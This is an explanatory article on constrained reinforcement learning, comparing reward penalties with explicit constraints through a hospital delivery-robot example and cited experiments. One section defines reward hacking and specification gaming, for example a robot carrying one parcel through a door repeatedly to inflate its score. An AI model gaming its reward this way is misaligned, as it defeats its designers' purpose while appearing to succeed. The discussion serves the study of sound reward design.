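# Constraints written as reward penalties: why violations are hard to diagnose, and what to do instead

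## Rewards, costs and penalties: the background

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers train robots, industrial controllers and language models this way, and most of these systems have to do a job while staying within limits. For example, a robot must not drain its battery, and a chatbot's answers must not exceed a certain length. A common way to teach a limit is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the system breaks it, which combines the job and the limit into one number. The main alternative keeps the limits separate from the score and accepts only behaviour that respects every limit. The two problems can have different solutions, even though they look equivalent on paper.

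### How a policy is trained

A robot that delivers parcels inside a hospital is in some *state* at every step. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, load and battery charge and the people in the corridor. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving on or waiting for the lift. The world then moves to a new state and the robot receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. Here it gets one point for each parcel delivered and nothing otherwise. The *policy* is the learned rule that chooses an action in each state, usually by giving each available action a probability. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, in this case a shift, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

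Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the ways a shift might go. Most algorithms also *discount* rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma), a little below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a parcel that counts as 1 if delivered now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if delivered two steps from now. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end.

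A reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so the learner needs a forecast of future rewards. The *value* of a state is the expected return from following the policy from that state onwards. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes many modern systems as having an *actor*, which selects actions, and a *critic*, which estimates values and passes its forecasting error back to the actor. Suppose the critic's forecast in the lobby is 4 points. The robot takes the lift, earns nothing on the way, and arrives on a floor where the forecast is 5. Discounted by one step, 5 becomes 4.5, which is half a point higher than the lobby forecast, so the actor makes "take the lift" more likely in the lobby. That half point is an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues,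 2017) defines as the expected return after taking the action minus the value of the state.

All of this depends on the reward. If the reward counts only parcels, the critic predicts only parcels, and training will favour draining the battery or brushing past patients wherever that gets more parcels delivered.

### Two ways to write a limit

Now give the robot two limits. It may use at most 100 units of battery charge per shift, and it may make at most two close passes, a close pass being one in which it drives at full speed within half a metre of a person. Energy used and close passes made are *costs*: measured quantities that a limit restricts. With the energy limit alone, the penalty version of the task is

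maximise E[R] − w · E[V]

where E[ ] means the average over many shifts, R is the return from parcels, and V is the violation, the number of units by which a shift goes over 100 (zero if it stays under). The *penalty weight* w converts units of charge into parcels. The constrained version is

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where C is the total energy used in a shift and d is the limit, 100. No weight appears in it. Adding the safety limit puts a second weight and a second violation into the penalty version's one sum. In the constrained version it adds a separate condition with its own cost and its own limit.

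A task in the constrained form is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Achiam and colleagues take the definition from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A CMDP adds cost functions C₁ to Cₘ with limits d₁ to dₘ. A policy is *feasible* if the expected discounted total of each cost is at or below its limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

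That definition is easy to misread because the limit applies to an average and the costs are discounted. A robot that uses 80 units on half its shifts and 120 on the other half satisfies a limit of 100. The penalty above would still apply to the 120-unit shifts, because it is computed from each shift's excess. Discounting matters too. A robot that draws one unit at each of 100 steps uses 100 units of battery, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost is about 63. Someone who copies the formula and sets d = 100 therefore gets a looser limit than they intended.

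An invented example shows how the penalised problem and the CMDP can have different solutions. Driving fast, the robot delivers 12 parcels a shift on 120 units of charge; driving slowly, it delivers 9 on 80 units. Either way it makes one close pass. With an energy limit of 100 units and a penalty weight of 0.1, fast driving scores 12 − 0.1 × 20 = 10 and slow driving scores 9. The best policy under the penalty is therefore to drive fast on every shift, which exceeds the energy limit. The CMDP excludes that policy. Its solution is to toss a coin at the start of each shift to choose between fast and slow driving, which averages 10.5 parcels on exactly 100 units. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no chance, but in a CMDP every such policy may be worse than one that randomises. The 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with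 a two-state example.

The energy limit in this example is *binding*, meaning that it holds the robot back. Raising it from 100 to 104 units lets the robot drive fast on 60% of its shifts instead of 50%, which lifts the average from 10.5 parcels to 10.8. The robot makes only one of the two close passes it is allowed, so the safety limit is not binding and raising it to three would gain nothing. The right penalty weight depends directly on the limit's *shadow price*, which is the gain per unit of loosening. For the energy limit, this is 0.075 parcels per unit of charge.

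Penalties also differ in whether the weight multiplies the whole cost or only the excess over the limit. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) criticizes objectives that penalize the whole cost, so that the robot is penalized for the first unit of charge it uses as well as the hundred-and-first. It exempts classical penalty methods, which penalize only the excess. Engineers call both of these penalties, so it is worth checking which one a training script uses.

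### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Penalties are often called *reward shaping*, which causes confusion because shaping in the strict sense comes with a guarantee that penalties lack. Shaping began as a learning aid. When the real reward is far off, a designer adds smaller rewards along the way. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this with a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of the fault in lecture slides. Each step loses 1 point, a step towards the goal earns 3 extra, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forward and one step back then net +2 − 1 = +1, so without discounting an endless loop is worth more than reaching the goal.

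Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the cure in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and for each move from s to a next state s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Whatever potentials the designer picks, the best policy stays the same.

A two-step example shows why. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot goes from the depot (potential 2) through a corridor (potential 5) to a ward (potential 0), where the episode ends. The first step adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The second adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which discounting shrinks to −4.5, so the total is −2. If the robot goes through the lift (potential 8) instead, the first step adds 5.2 and the second adds −8, discounted to −7.2, so the total is again −2. The intermediate potential cancels, leaving only the negative of the starting potential. Every route from the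 depot gets the same −2, so the ranking of routes cannot change. As Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a lap of a circuit can still contain steps with a positive bonus. However, no policy can raise its total by looping.

It matters that the potential is zero at the ward, where the episode ends. Over an episode of N steps, the added terms sum to γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state). A policy can influence which state it finishes in, so these terms can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a case with two possible endings, one with reward 0 and potential 1000, the other with reward 100 and potential 10. For any γ above about 0.1, the shaped rewards favour the ending with reward 0. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

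Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added term may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Much of what people call shaping is of this other kind. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note that researchers sometimes use the word for arbitrary changes to the reward, and they reserve it for the potential-based form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write that most shaping in practice consists of rule-of-thumb bonuses, such as +0.2 for picking up a key. In their own experiments, a language model wrote the rewards, which may include penalties for making no progress, and they don't claim that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

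For a penalty on violations, the guarantee would be unwelcome, since the designer adds the penalty to change the best policy. Whether an energy penalty does so can depend on the value of Φ at the end of the shift. Suppose the robot starts each shift with 150 units, never recharges during it, and loses 0.1 points for every unit it draws. At each step, this penalty is a potential-based term, with γ = 1 and Φ equal to 0.1 times the remaining charge. Over a shift it comes to −12 points for fast driving and −8 for slow, enough to make slow driving the better policy. If Φ is instead set to zero at the end of the shift, following Grześ's rule, both styles lose exactly 15 points and fast driving is again the better policy.

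### Misspecified rewards and gamed rewards

*Reward misspecification* means that maximising the reward does not produce what the designer wanted. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes it as a gap between the proxy reward used in training and a true reward that nobody can access directly. The fast-driving robot above is an example. Its designer wanted at most 100 units per shift but set the penalty weight too low, so the reward is highest at 120. The robot exceeds the limit without exploiting any loophole.

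A policy engages in *specification gaming* when it scores well on the stated reward but defeats the reward's purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare this to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the marks. If the system counted every door scan as a delivery, the delivery robot could game its reward by carrying one parcel back and forth through the same door. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally define a proxy reward as unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

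Papers use the term "reward hacking" loosely too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats it as a synonym for "specification gaming", while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what happens during training and studies specification gaming in models already in use. *AI Finds A Way* does distinguish cases where the reward is flawed and the designer has to rewrite it from cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment has a bug or leaves a rule implicit, so the designer has to fix the environment. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists under reward hacking a drone that earns reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. This seems more like a missing limit than a trick, and a separate energy cost would address it directly.

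### Why engineers reach for penalties

A penalty leaves the designer with a single objective, which every standard training tool accepts. Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties but acknowledge their advantages. Fixed penalties need no extra variables and no special step to bring the model back within its limits. They work for any differentiable problem, and each training step takes about as much computation as it would without limits. For the delivery robot, adding a penalty may take only one line in the function that computes the reward.

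In the constrained form, Achiam and colleagues define a separate value function and advantage function for each cost, so their learner has more to estimate than reward alone. Multiplier methods, which tune the weights during training, add at least one variable per limit. For a long time, few methods were available. Linear programming solves a small CMDP whose transition probabilities are known, but Achiam and colleagues reported in 2017 that methods for high-dimensional control were lacking. They presented their own algorithm as the first general-purpose one with guarantees of near-satisfaction of the constraints at every training step.

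Ramirez and colleagues accept a penalty on something the designer is willing to trade, which for the robot might be the smoothness of its ride. They object to using a penalty when the requirement is non-negotiable. The designer therefore has to decide whether 100 units of charge is non-negotiable or only a preference before writing down either formula.

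## Stating the requirement before training

### Preference or requirement

Ramirez and colleagues treat the choice between a preference and a requirement as conceptual rather than algorithmic. Under their test, a quantity that must stay above, below or within a meaningful threshold is a requirement and belongs in a constraint. If the designer only wants to discourage the quantity or trade it against other goals, it is a preference, and a penalty may describe it better. It helps to ask whether a policy that narrowly misses the threshold but does the job superbly would be acceptable. In one of their examples, a model built to run on a particular device does not ship if it exceeds its memory budget, however accurate it is, so the budget is a requirement.

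They accept penalties for regularisers, such as terms that keep a model simple, and for proxy quantities with no clear threshold. A hospital may want its delivery robot to be quiet, but perhaps nobody can name the noise level at which the robot becomes unacceptable. A hard limit would then impose a threshold that the problem doesn't have. They also concede that a moderately tuned penalty often gives an acceptable trade-off, but add that this is not the same as meeting a requirement.

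The same quantity can be an objective or a constraint, depending on what the developer needs. Language models that reason at length are more expensive to run, and researchers have treated answer length both ways. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) maximises correctness subject to a budget of tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) minimises length while requiring performance to reach a threshold. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power would probably want the token budget, and one who has promised customers a certain accuracy would want the performance threshold.

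### The delivery robot's two limits

The robot in the earlier example could only drive fast or slowly. From here on it can spend any amount of energy, and the numbers are new. On e units of energy it makes

D(e) = 18 + 0.7(e − 10) − 0.05(e − 10)²

deliveries per shift, for e between about 5 and 20. That gives 18 deliveries on 10 units and 19.2 on 12. The curve peaks at 20.45 deliveries on 17 units, after which the robot is rushing and braking so much that extra energy costs it deliveries.

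A requirement can have a limit above zero. Suppose the hospital requires that the robot use at most 10 units of charge per shift and pass too close to a person at most once in 100 shifts. The hospital keeps the remaining charge in reserve so that the robot never blocks a corridor, and it would not accept more close passes in exchange for any number of extra parcels.

Without the energy limit, the robot would do best to use 17 units, so the limit is binding. The shadow price is the slope of the curve at 10 units, which is 0.7 deliveries per unit of energy. Tossing a coin between two driving styles no longer helps, because the curve flattens as energy rises. Using 8 units on half the shifts and 12 on the other half would average 17.8 deliveries, slightly fewer than using 10 units on every shift.

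### Limits on averages, shifts and steps

"At most 10 units per shift" still leaves room for interpretation. Let X be the total cost of one shift and d the limit. The standard CMDP limits the average:

E[X] ≤ d

Liu and colleagues chose this form because an olympiad problem needs more tokens than simple arithmetic. They trained one model with an average budget of 2,000 tokens. It used 1,556 tokens per answer on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 3,976 on the harder AIME 2024. A limit of 2,000 tokens on every answer would have prevented the model from using that many on AIME.

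The same flexibility is a fault when the limit is on harm. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They score each answer so that anything above zero is unsafe. A model that gives one answer scoring −10 and another scoring +5 averages −2.5, so it satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They also found this in a real model, whose average was already within the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training against the average limit did not make it safer. The problem is worst when scores can go below zero, because very safe answers can then offset unsafe ones.

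Even when costs are never negative, an agent can meet a limit on average cost and still exceed that limit in some episodes. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained an agent on a simulated driving task with such a limit. The agent's mean cost ended slightly below the limit, but single episodes often exceeded it, sometimes by more than a factor of two.

A budget for each episode rules this out:

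X ≤ d in every shift

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. An average limit is nearly useless here, because charge left over from yesterday's trip does not move a car stranded today. But a stricter limit, on each trip or shift, can reduce performance. Suppose the delivery robot's energy use varies by one unit either way, depending on the crowds. It can aim for 10 units under an average limit but only 9 under a per-shift limit, which loses about 0.75 deliveries per shift. With a per-shift limit, the policy also needs access to the remaining budget throughout the shift.

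Strict budgets are also harder to enforce in training. *Leash* (2025) aimed to keep every answer from a language model below a target length, but its method limits only the average length, because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the limit on every possible answer.

A per-shift budget still lets the robot use 8 of its 10 units in a reckless first hour. To forbid that, the designer needs a limit on each step:

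c_t ≤ d_t at every step t

where c_t is the cost of step t and d_t the limit at that step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention a speed limit that changes along a road. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want a squatting humanoid robot to keep its base at least 0.4 metres off the ground at every moment. A step limit does not control totals, however. If the delivery robot may draw at most 0.2 units per step and draws 0.15 on each of 100 steps, it never breaks the step limit and still uses 15 units.

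*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) describes an "anytime" version of these limits, in which the running total must stay within the budget at every moment rather than only at the end. If costs are never negative, the two versions are equivalent, because the total is highest at the end. They differ if the robot can recharge. A robot with a budget of 10 units that draws 13 and then regains 5 finishes on a net 8, which is within the budget, but it violates the anytime limit because it dipped into the reserve before recharging.

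### Limits on rare and severe violations

Some violations are impossible to rule out completely, and a designer may instead limit how likely they are:

P(X > d) ≤ δ

where δ (delta) is the accepted probability. For a drone or a walking robot, Mestres and colleagues use the version P(any unsafe state during the episode) ≤ δ, which fits requirements such as a maximum probability of collision.

The robot's safety limit of "at most one close pass in 100 shifts" could mean that at most 1% of shifts contain a close pass, or that the average number of close passes per shift is at most 0.01. A robot could meet the first limit and fail the second if it had no close passes except in one shift out of 200, when a sensor failed and it made ten. Only 0.5% of its shifts would contain a close pass, but its average would be 0.05 per shift, five times the limit. A robot that meets the limit on the average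 always meets the limit on the probability, because the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability. The robot's requirement will therefore be the stricter one, an average of at most 0.01 close passes per shift.

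Mestres and colleagues used such a substitute. When they trained directly on the probability, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. Leaving aside smoothing and discounting, their substitute keeps the expected number of unsafe steps per episode below δ. This can be much stricter than the original requirement. With δ = 0.05, the original allows a fall in one episode out of 20. If each fall leaves the robot in an unsafe position for 100 steps, the substitute allows a fall in one episode out of 2,000.

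A requirement can also be stated as a percentage of time. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained video-game characters to stay off forbidden terrain and to avoid running out of energy, each 99% of the time. Each cost is 1 if the unwanted thing is happening at that step and 0 if not, so its average is the share of steps on which it happens. This makes the limit easy to choose. Roy and colleagues point out that other researchers, whose costs were on an arbitrary scale, first had to train an agent without limits to learn what range of values was typical. However, avoiding violations on 99% of steps does not mean that 99% of episodes are free of them. If violations occur independently on 1% of steps, only about 37% of 100-step episodes have none.

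Limits on a probability also ignore severity. Suppose the robot uses 9 units on 95 shifts out of 100 and 14 on the other five. It meets an average limit of 10, and it meets a limit that allows 5% of shifts to go over. It would still meet the 5% limit if the five bad shifts took 40 units each. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, covers this case by averaging over the worst outcomes only. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the usual formula, to which a designer adds a limit:

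CVaR_β(X) = min over η of { η + E[max(X − η, 0)] / (1 − β) } ≤ d

With β = 0.95, this is the average of the worst 5% of shifts. The best η is the *value at risk*, the level that at least 95% of shifts do not exceed. Here η is 9 units, so the formula gives 9 + (0.05 × 5)/0.05 = 14, well above the limit of 10. If only one shift in 100 took 14 units, the result would be exactly 10, and the CVaR limit would be met even though that shift would violate a per-shift budget.

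*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes language-model training methods that use CVaR as a goal rather than a limit, maximising the average score of a model's worst answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mean and CVaR differ only in how they weight outcomes, since the mean weights all of them equally and CVaR gives all its weight to the worst. Papers can use the name "CVaR" for different formulas, so the formula is worth checking. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a limit on E[max(X − d, 0)], the average excess over the budget. For the robot with five bad shifts, that formula gives 0.2 units instead of 14.

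The strictest form allows no violation at all:

P(c_t ≤ d_t at every step t) = 1

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this even during training, and says it matters in planetary exploration and healthcare. A rover cannot learn to avoid cliffs by trial and error, because the first fall could destroy it. The per-shift budget can also take this form, as P(X ≤ d) = 1, which *Saute RL* (2022) describes as much stronger than an average or CVaR limit. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring such certainty usually lowers reward. For language models, Peng and colleagues describe finding a model that is never unsafe as notoriously difficult, if not impossible. They instead train on the average of max(C, 0), where C is an answer's harm score. Safe answers then count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones, so the average can reach zero only if no answer is unsafe.

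Even this form permits any behaviour that the definition of a violation leaves out. If a close pass means passing within half a metre, a robot that passes every patient at 51 centimetres commits no violations. A limit on the average time spent within a metre of people would forbid this.

### What to write down

The designer can now write the robot's two requirements precisely enough for someone else to check them. The people and instruments below are invented.

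| | Energy | Close passes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Charge drawn from the battery | Passes at full speed within half a metre of a person |
| Unit | Energy units | Number of passes |
| Limit | 10 in every shift | 0.01 per shift on average |
| Period | One shift, without discounting | All shifts in a quarter, for each robot |
| Measurement | Battery meter | Speed and distance logs, with a sample checked on video |
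| Who may change it | Head of logistics | Hospital safety officer |

The period has to make clear whether shifts are counted for each robot or for all robots together. In a hospital where 50 robots each work two shifts a day, one close pass per 100 shifts across all robots amounts to one every day. An average also depends on the mix of cases. The model that Liu and colleagues trained to a budget of 2,000 tokens averaged 2,462 across four mathematics benchmarks, which had different questions and a higher maximum length. Anyone who limits an average should therefore record which cases it covers.

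Measurement is hardest when the cost is a judgement. In Safe RLHF, a method for training language models to be both helpful and harmless, the cost is a harm score from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers. The limit then applies to the score, so the designer needs separate evidence that the score tracks harm. Rare events are difficult for a different reason: they take a lot of testing. If 1% of shifts contained a close pass, 100 shifts would still include none about 37% of the time. It takes about 300 shifts without a close pass to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

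Naming who may change the limit matters more when the limit is easier to change. Moghimi and Ávila Pires built an agent that takes its cost budget as an input, so an operator can raise the budget after training without retraining the agent. This is convenient, and their plots of reward against budget could help someone choose a sensible limit, but it also lets whoever controls the input change the requirement. With a fixed penalty, a change to the requirement can be harder to notice because, as Ramirez and colleagues argue, lowering the penalty weight can pass for ordinary tuning.

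If the training method needs a different form of the limit, the designer should write that form down separately and leave the original requirement unchanged. Wachi and colleagues found that widely used software libraries mostly implement limits on the average and budgets that hold in every episode, so a designer who wants something else may have to approximate it. The limit can also change during training. When Mestres and colleagues taught their humanoid to crawl, they began with a maximum height of 0.3 metres and tightened it to 0.2 metres, which is the limit the finished policy has to meet.

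## Choosing a penalty weight, and when no weight works

### A weight is an exchange rate

A penalty weight sets how much extra reward makes up for a violation. If the delivery robot earns 1 point per delivery and loses 0.5 points for each unit of energy above its limit, one more delivery offsets two units over the limit. Above the limit, using more energy still raises the robot's score as long as the next unit adds more than half a delivery. How much energy it ends up using therefore depends on how deliveries increase with energy use, as well as on the weight.

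The slope of the curve is the number of extra deliveries per extra unit of energy:

D′(e) = 0.7 − 0.1(e − 10)

This is 0.7 at 10 units, 0.5 at 12, 0.3 at 14 and zero at 17. Suppose the designer penalises only the energy above 10 units, so that the robot maximises

D(e) − w · max(e − 10, 0)

Above 10 units, each further unit adds D′(e) to the reward and subtracts w as a penalty. The reward is highest where the two are equal, at e = 17 − 10w. A weight of 0.5 gives 12 units and a weight of 0.3 gives 14, both over the limit. With a weight of 0.7 or more, the penalty on even the first unit above 10 is at least as large as the reward it adds, so the robot does best to stop at exactly 10. Using less would lower the reward, because energy below 10 units carries no penalty and each unit there still adds at least 0.7 deliveries.

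The turning point is the shadow price, which is the gain per unit from loosening the limit. Each unit over the limit gains the robot 0.7 and incurs a penalty of w, so exceeding the limit is worthwhile whenever w is below 0.7.

Many training scripts penalise all the energy the robot uses, so it maximises D(e) − w · e. The robot then uses 17 − 10w units, whether that is above or below the limit.

| Weight | Energy used, penalty on excess only | Deliveries | Energy used, penalty on all energy | Deliveries |
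|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 | 20.0 | 14 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 19.2 | 12 | 19.2 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 18.0 | 10 | 18.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18.0 | 8 | 16.4 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 18.0 | 6 | 14.4 |

With a penalty on all energy use, only a weight of exactly 0.7 gives the right answer. A weight of 0.9 leaves two units of the allowance unused and loses 1.6 deliveries per shift. If the penalty applies only to energy above the allowance, the designer just has to avoid setting the weight too low.

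Either way, the designer needs some idea of the shadow price, which is rarely available in advance. Here it comes from a formula for D(e), but in a real system, such as the heating of a building, someone would have to measure it. It also changes whenever the problem does. If the hospital raises the limit to 12 units, the shadow price falls to 0.5. If the limit stays at 10 but a colleague rescales the reward to 2 points per delivery, the shadow price doubles to 1.4, and a weight of 0.7 that used to hold the robot at 10 units now lets it use 13.5. The rescaling doesn't change what a limit of 10 units means. Ramirez and colleagues make the general point that a limit is in the units of the thing it restricts, while a weight compares quantities in different units and has no meaning on its own. With several limits, the designer has to choose the weights jointly, since a robot that slows down to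 save energy will probably also make fewer close passes.

### When a large enough weight is exact

Optimisation theory has a name for penalties like the one on excess energy. A penalty is *exact* if some finite weight makes the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same solutions. The result is standard, and textbooks such as Jorge Nocedal and Stephen Wright's *Numerical Optimization* (2006) cover it. Take the problem of maximising f(x) while keeping costs g₁(x) to gₘ(x) at or below limits d₁ to dₘ, and replace it with maximising

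f(x) − w · Σ max(gᵢ(x) − dᵢ, 0)

If f is concave, every gᵢ is convex, and the solution has finite shadow prices, any w above the largest shadow price gives exactly the constrained solutions.

The robot's D is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at 10 units, and D(e) is at most 18 + 0.7(e − 10). If w is at least 0.7, subtracting the penalty w(e − 10) above 10 units leaves at most 18, which the robot already gets at the limit.

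The penalty has to be proportional to the excess, but designers often square the excess because a squared penalty has no kink and is easier to optimise. The robot then settles at 10 + 0.7/(0.1 + 2w) units, which is 10.33 for w = 1 and 10.03 for w = 10. No finite weight brings it down to 10, because a squared penalty is almost zero for a very small excess.

The shadow prices also have to be finite. In a concave problem, they are finite if some choice satisfies every limit with room to spare. Without such a choice, there may be no finite weight that enforces the limits. For example, if we maximise x subject to x² ≤ 0, only x = 0 is allowed, but x − wx² is largest at x = 1/(2w), which is above zero however large w is.

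Concavity is the condition most likely to fail for learned policies. Without it, a weaker version of the theorem still holds under similar conditions. Once w exceeds the largest shadow price, the constrained solution scores higher than every choice close to it, but a distant choice that badly violates the limit may still have a better score.

Finally, the penalty has to apply to the same quantity as the limit. The robot's energy limit applies to every shift, so the penalty should apply to each shift's excess energy use, which the reward function can compute. The safety limit allows an average of 0.01 close passes per shift. An exact penalty for it would be w · max(E[C] − 0.01, 0), where C is the number of close passes in a shift. A reward function that scores one shift at a time cannot compute this, because the average cannot be determined from a single shift. The designer can penalize every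 close pass instead, but that penalizes all close passes rather than only the excess over the limit, and it works only with the right weight.

### Why a very large weight is no cure

Any weight above 0.7 works for energy in theory, but the theorem covers only the best policy under the penalty. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy, so a very large weight such as 1,000 isn't necessarily safe.

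Large penalties on rare events add noise. Suppose the robot makes a close pass in 1% of shifts and loses M points each time. This gives the return a standard deviation of about 0.1M. To tell apart two routes that differ by one delivery, the learner must estimate each route's average return to within perhaps half a delivery. Counting only the penalty's noise, that takes about 4 shifts per route when M is 10 and about 40,000 when M is 1,000. Rescaling the reward does not help, because it shrinks the value of a delivery by the same factor. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses an infinitely large penalty in small problems where the learner can keep a table of values, but warns that this may be infeasible with neural networks because the extra variance makes training unstable. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) similarly objects that a published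 exact-penalty method needs a sufficiently large weight, and that large weights can amplify errors in the estimated gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy.

Large penalties can also teach a policy to do nothing. Early in training, the robot might make 3 deliveries and 2 close passes per shift. At 10 points per close pass, it scores −17, while a parked robot scores 0. A skilled robot would make 18 deliveries with hardly any close passes, but the learner may discover parking first and then get no practice at delivering. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) suggest in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* that, because the task reward is small at the start, an agent with a large penalty may attend only to the constraint and settle quickly on a poor policy.

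Kalweit and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. They rewarded it for driving close to a desired speed and penalised it for changing lanes and for not keeping right. They tried 50 randomly chosen pairs of weights. With every pair, the car either drove fast and broke the rules often, or broke them rarely and drove quite slowly. For comparison with other methods, they chose the pair with the fewest violations, but they first had to exclude pairs under which the car only drove straight ahead. A separate check blocked unsafe lane changes throughout, so these results concern only the comfort and keep-right rules.

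Even a perfectly trained robot will accept some violations under a finite penalty M. If an action gains g deliveries and causes a violation with probability p, the expected penalty is pM, and the robot benefits from the action whenever g is larger than pM. Suppose M is 150 and the robot can use two shortcuts. One adds 0.5 deliveries per shift and causes 0.005 close passes, for an expected penalty of 0.75. The other adds 4 deliveries and causes 0.02 close passes, for an expected penalty of 3. The hospital's limit is 0.01 close passes, so the robot avoids the permitted shortcut and takes the forbidden one. Raising M to 250 stops the forbidden shortcut, but the permitted one stays unused. If the hospital's rule were "never", no finite M would be enough for every case, because the expected penalty would still be smaller than the gain if the violation were unlikely enough.

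### What happened when researchers tried several weights

In the best-known early test, from 2017, Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to run in a wide circle while staying inside a safe zone narrower than the circle. They compared their constrained method with fixed penalties of weight 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the ant ran for reward and violated the safety constraint heavily. With a weight of 5, it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward. They tried no weights between 1 and 5, so a weight of 2 or 3 might have worked. The ant's behaviour may also jump from one extreme to the other, as it does for the two-speed robot in the earlier example. With a penalty on its excess energy, that robot drives fast on every shift for any weight below 0.15 and slowly on every shift for any weight above it.

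A year later, Tessler and colleagues tested whether a penalty weight that suits one robot suits another. They trained six simulated robots to move forward while keeping average motor torque below 25%, a limit meant to prolong motor life. They trained each robot with the same four weights: 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. The table gives average torque and then reward for four of the robots.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 |
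|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 |
| Half-Cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 |
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 |

A weight of 0.1 worked reasonably well for the ant, which met the limit and kept about three quarters of its reward. The same weight stopped the half-cheetah from earning any reward and left the swimmer over the limit. The humanoid exceeded the limit at every weight, and its torque was highest under the largest one, which suggests that a larger penalty doesn't always improve compliance.

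The results are noisy, though. A fifth robot, the walker, used 24.6% torque with no penalty and 28.4% with a weight of 0.00001, which is probably too small to have had a real effect. The weights tested are also far apart, so a good setting for the half-cheetah may lie between 0.00001 and 0.1. The sweep is good evidence that weights do not transfer between robots, but much weaker evidence that no weight would have worked for a given robot.

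Both studies are old, and training algorithms have changed since. But Belouadah and colleagues still describe penalty methods as needing careful tuning, and say that poor tuning leads to overly conservative policies or persistent violations.

Ramirez and colleagues counted the training runs needed to tune a penalty weight. In their example from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, at least half of the network's parameters had to be zero. They began with one penalty weight that left 25% of the parameters in use and another that left 85%, then repeatedly tried a weight between the two that had come closest to 50%. Getting within one percentage point of 50% took five more runs, for a total of seven full training runs. This search works because a larger penalty weight reliably removes more parameters. The torque results suggest that the effect of a larger weight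 may be less predictable in reinforcement learning.

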